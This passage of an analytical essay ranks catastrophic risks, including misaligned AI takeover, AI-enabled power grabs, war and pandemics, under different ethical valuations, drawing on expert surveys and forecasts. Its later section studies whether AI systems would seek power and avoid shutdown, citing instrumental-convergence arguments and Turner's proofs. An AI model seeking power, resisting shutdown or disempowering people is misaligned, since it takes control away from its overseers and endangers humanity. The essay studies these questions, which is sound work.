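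The ethical choice matters much less for which risk ranks first. Takeover ranks first by deaths if its probability is above 2%, and by long-run loss if its probability is above 2.5%. Counting lost benefits also gives a threshold of about 2.5%. The ethical choice therefore affects whether takeover ranks first only for someone who estimates its probability at between 2% and 2.5%. Below that range, war ranks first by deaths and the power grab ranks first by long-run loss.

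The two thresholds are this close partly by luck. The longtermist's threshold would rise to 5% if every power grab became permanent, and fall to about 0.6% if only one in eight did. In either case the ethical choice would change the ranking for more people, but informed estimates of the chance of a takeover vary much more widely than these thresholds.

### Which events the ethical choice moves

Switching from deaths to long-run loss multiplies an event's score by L ÷ D. That factor is 40 for the power grab, 1.6 for the takeover, and 0.1 for both war and the pandemic. Because war and the pandemic have the same factor, war scores twice as high as the pandemic on either valuation, and only a different factual estimate could reverse their order. The power grab's score increases 400-fold relative to war and the pandemic, which is why it moves so far up the ranking.

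The ethical choice raises the importance of the takeover relative to war and the pandemic 16-fold, slightly less than the 20-fold difference between the two probabilities of takeover. Some other factual disagreements are larger. Righetti's death toll for an engineered epidemic, for instance, is 160 times lower than the one in the example. For any pair of events, one can compare the effect of the ethical choice with the size of the factual disagreement among well-informed people. If the factual disagreement is much larger, arguing about population ethics is a poor use of time.

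### What people disagree about

The 20-fold gap in the example is small compared with those in real disputes. In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute recruited 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and had them work together for eight weeks. At the end, the median worried participant put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, and the median sceptic put it at 0.12%, about 170 times lower. Both medians had barely changed. The organisers chose people who disagreed strongly, so the gap overstates the spread among experts in general.

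The participants could summarise each other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain the gap. They disagreed about how soon AI would far surpass people, how often AI systems would develop goals that could lead to extinction, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly and distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps. The worried group started from the observation that more intelligent species have often been fatal to less intelligent ones when they arrived. These are all disagreements about facts, but the project asked about a probability, so it was unlikely to uncover ethical ones. Its results are therefore better evidence that factual disagreement is large than that ethical disagreement is small.

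The two groups' forecasts were much closer over a longer period. The worried group gave a 40% chance that AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low wellbeing within the next thousand years, and the sceptics gave 30%. The median sceptic expected AI to displace people as the main force shaping events in 2450, and the median worried participant expected it in 2045. For a longtermist, who cares about a catastrophe in 2450 nearly as much as one in 2045, the groups almost agree, but for someone who counts only people alive today, few of whom could live to see 2450, the disagreement is still very large.

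Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, used several language models to break down what guests on the Lex Fridman podcast said about AI into chains of premises, then compared optimists with pessimists to find where each pair's reasoning diverged. On existential risk, 40% of the underlying disagreements were about what causes what, 26% were about forecasts, 19% were about current facts and 11% were about values. For example, the AI researchers Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy both treat extinction as unacceptable, but they disagree about whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up and whether people could recover from a failure.

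The speakers left about two-fifths of their value premises unstated, so the models had to infer them, and people may reason differently in private. A more important limitation is that these optimists and pessimists were arguing about how dangerous AI is, while the ethical choice matters mainly for comparing dangers. Two people who both find extinction unacceptable may still disagree about whether a permanent dictatorship is worse than a pandemic that kills 400 million people.

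Some of the factual disagreement may come from unfamiliarity with the arguments. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of AI experts, the respondents who knew least about AI safety were also the least worried about catastrophe. Their lack of worry could instead explain their unfamiliarity, since people who find the danger implausible have little reason to read about it.

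### People with similar concerns

In February 2026, the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for leaders in the field, surveyed people who were due to attend. The 59 who agreed to share their answers gave a median 25% chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100, with answers ranging from 5% to 95%. They also rated whether the field should put more or less effort into each risk, on a scale from −2 to +2. AI-enabled human takeover, another name for the power grab, averaged +0.78, and 43 of the 59 wanted more work on it. Misaligned AI takeover averaged −0.14.

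Within that second average, respondents who thought AGI was as likely as not to arrive by 2032 leaned towards more work on misaligned AI, while those who expected it later leaned clearly towards less. The survey didn't ask about population ethics, but all respondents were concerned enough about existential risk to attend, so their moral views probably varied less than the public's. Their priorities still varied with their forecasts of when AGI would arrive.

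Critics objected to how the organisers presented the results. One commenter pointed out that they had invited people partly for sharing a cluster of ideas, given them memos by prominent members of that cluster arguing for more work on human takeovers, and then reported the answers as the views of the field's leaders. The commenter guessed that the cluster accounts for about 30% of thinking about existential risk. An organiser replied that many attendees had probably answered before reading the memos, and that attendees' own votes had soon determined which memos were prominent. The selection makes the 25% figure a poor guide to what experts in general believe. It affects the comparison between early and late forecasters less, since the organisers selected both groups in the same way.

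The question was also ambiguous about whether the budget was growing or fixed, so some respondents may have asked for more of everything while others had to mark something down. The −0.14 may therefore mean only that work on misaligned AI already gets a large share, not that respondents think a takeover would be less harmful.

MacAskill made this point about neglect in reply to Hutchinson, estimating that effective altruists and AI safety researchers put 10 to 100 times as much money and labour into AI safety as into preventing extreme concentrations of human power. If each doubling of spending removes the same share of a risk, an extra dollar removes 10 to 100 times as large a share of the power-grab risk as of the takeover risk. Where that dollar does more good also depends on the ethical choice. With the main inputs, the takeover scores four times as high as the power grab by long-run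 loss, so the dollar does 2.5 to 25 times as much good against power grabs. By deaths, the takeover scores 100 times as high, so the dollar does one to ten times as much good against takeover.

MacAskill also asked 16 people at the summit where they would send a highly capable person who could work on anything. Out of nine areas, they ranked AI-enabled concentration of human power first, misaligned power-seeking AI second and biological risks fifth. MacAskill warned that the sample was tiny and probably biased by who chose to answer. Replacing a few respondents could have reversed the top two.

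Hutchinson attributes this shift in priorities mostly to factual developments. Alignment looks more promising than many people expected. AI is improving slowly enough for ambitious people to plan how to use it, but too fast for governments to prepare. American institutions also look less able to restrain a president or a company. In the worked example, changes like these might halve the chance of a takeover to 5% and double the chance of a power grab to 10%, so the two would tie by long-run loss, at 4% each. By deaths, the takeover would still score 25 times as high, and the order of the four events wouldn't change. A longtermist therefore has good reason to follow American politics when ranking AI risks, while someone who counts only deaths can mostly ignore it.

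### Harms that are already happening

Some critics reject both valuations because they leave out what AI is doing to people now. Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) argue this in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, written for AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit that campaigns on the effects of automated systems. They take long-term risks seriously and agree that future people matter, but they object that multiplying even a 1% chance of extinction by a nearly endless line of future generations makes every present harm look negligible. They add that probabilities of AI disaster are opinions that researchers collect from experts, unlike the frequencies found by tossing a coin many times, and that the calculation looks neutral but favours whatever is easiest to count. They also argue that distant catastrophes suit AI companies because worrying about them costs investors nothing today.

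The complaint about endless generations applies to ranking by long-run loss but not to ranking by deaths among people alive today, where takeover also comes first with the main inputs. But counting only deaths misses most of the harm from discrimination, surveillance and lost jobs, which seldom kill anyone directly. If AI were certain to make the rest of everyone's life 0.5% worse, the total loss to people alive today would be about the same as the expected loss from pandemic deaths. Making life 1% worse would match the expected loss from war, and 5% would match takeover. Nobody knows whether the harms AI already causes are that large, but 0.5% is not an absurd figure, and a list of only catastrophes leaves these harms out.

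Loi and colleagues also suggest that longtermists neglect slower routes to disaster. Violations of human rights could weaken democracy, and weak democracies could fail to cooperate, leaving the world unable to deal with an existential threat. They admit that showing such a bias would take empirical research. The ranking can account for their point, since anyone who believes it should raise the probability of a power grab and perhaps of the other events.

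If people have rights that no benefit elsewhere can outweigh, a government may not put everyone under surveillance to prevent a takeover, however the expected harms compare. Such rights limit what people may do about a risk without changing how bad the risk is, so someone can accept them and keep the same ranking.

Some critics also fear that talk of extinction distracts people from present harms. The University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios* describes three online experiments in which the political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested this with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain. Headlines about AI catastrophe made participants more afraid of catastrophe, but they still worried more about biased decisions and job losses. This is good evidence about ordinary readers' attention, but weaker evidence against Loi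 and colleagues, who are more concerned about where funders put their money and whom they place in legislators' offices.

### Whether AI systems would seek power

Another objection concerns the probability of takeover itself. Many people who expect a takeover rely on *instrumental convergence*, the idea that capable AI systems will pursue some things, such as power, whatever else they want, because those things are useful for almost any goal. Thorstad (2026) argues in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* that this idea is too weak to support the conclusion. Money would help with many of Thorstad's goals, but Thorstad wouldn't rob a bank even if sure of getting away with it, because other things matter too. People who predict a takeover have to show that AI systems would want power so much, and care so little about the consequences, that they would permanently disempower humanity to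 get it.

Thorstad thinks the usual evidence falls well short of this. In a well-known experiment, an AI agent that had learned to open chests with keys began collecting keys for their own sake. A simple program in a small game may do that, but a system trained on much of human writing has learned why it would be a mistake. When Thorstad asked GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours to cure cancer faster, it said it would not and gave sensible moral reasons. That is weak evidence, because a model may not do what it says it would. Thorstad also concedes that a system planning to disempower people would not announce it. Davidson warns that training that rewards results could give later systems drives that do not come from human writing.

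Formal proofs of power-seeking have a different problem. Alexander Turner and colleagues proved that, for most possible goals, an agent does best by keeping its options open, and so by avoiding shutdown, which leaves it only one option. Thorstad imagines replacing the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states where an agent can only do things like count sheep and can never leave. Dreamland offers more options than the outside world, so the same theorem implies that most agents would go there and stay. If a clever agent would see that Dreamland is no different from being switched off, then counting options is not a good way to predict what it would do.

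Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, defends part of the idea. Tarsney considers an agent whose goals we know nothing about, treats those goals as if they were drawn at random, and asks whether the agent would be more likely than not to choose the more powerful position. In a precise sense it would, but in many situations no option clearly gives more power than the others, and there the result has no predictive value. It is more predictive for agents with a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, which are the agents that matter for a takeover.

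Tarsney's argument doesn't rebut Thorstad's strongest point, that developers don't choose an AI system's goals at random. Similarly, a person with decent values could in theory have had terrible ones, but their decency isn't mere luck. How reassuring this is depends on how well training works, and Tarsney thinks it is still unclear whether reliably removing dangerous tendencies will be hard.

Thorstad shows that a common argument fails to prove its conclusion, but not that the conclusion is unlikely. To change which risk ranks first in the example, a reader who starts with a 10% probability of takeover would have to cut it to a fifth of that if counting deaths, or a quarter if counting long-run loss. Someone whose estimate rested entirely on instrumental convergence might do that. Thorstad suggests that such doubts make poverty and global health more attractive causes by comparison. A longtermist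 who shared the doubts could also move to the next item on the list, the power grab, which doesn't require an AI to have goals of its own.

### Errors to check for

Some differences between rankings look ethical but come from mistakes in the calculation. The size of the future raises the stakes of all four events equally, so a common mistake is to use it to justify a guessed probability, on the grounds that even a tiny chance of losing so much outweighs everything else. If the chance of a takeover is 0.1%, its long-run score is 0.08%, below war's 0.1%, however many people might live in the future. The probability of a takeover also doesn't depend on anyone's ethics, so it is the opposite mistake to treat takeover as impossible because you don't care about the far future.

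Another mistake is to judge one source by its worst outcome and another by its average. Someone who multiplies the toll of the example's worst pandemics, a fifth of humanity, by the full 10% chance of a pandemic gets a score of 2% instead of 0.5%, which moves the pandemic above war. People make the same mistake about power grabs when they assume every coup would last forever.

Counting the same deaths under two sources can also change the ranking. If a fifth of the expected deaths from AI takeover came from an engineered virus that AI systems used to take over, and those deaths were also counted under pandemics, the expected toll from pandemics would rise from 40 million to 120 million, above war's 80 million. Existing lists of risks often overlap like this. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts to rate 24 AI risks.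 Two of the five they rated most severe were "dangerous capabilities" and "weapons and cyberattacks". The researchers note that an AI system that helps make a bioweapon plausibly belongs in both, so adding the two scores would count it twice.

Severity scales can also hide an ethical choice. Saeri and colleagues counted harm as catastrophic if it killed more than a million people, cost more than $100 billion or did comparable damage to things like democracy. Shulman and Thornley valued a life at $7 million, which makes $100 billion worth about 14,000 lives, not a million. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that their levels may not match across types of harm, and suggest that permanent authoritarian rule might belong with 100 million deaths instead of one million. Someone who used their scale to rank power grabs would adopt a view of how bad tyranny is without having chosen it.

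A ranker can also overestimate the value of preventing one catastrophe by ignoring others that could still end humanity. Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, recalculates an estimate of what it would cost to reduce the risk of extinction from pathogens. One model behind the original estimate gave a cost of at most $5 per year of life saved, assuming that humanity would otherwise last a million years. If other dangers carry a 20% risk of extinction each century, the cost rises to between $50 and $200, because humanity's expected future is far shorter. This doesn't affect a ranking if the ranker applies the same background risk to every event, but it does if the figure for pandemics leaves out other dangers and the figure for takeover includes them.
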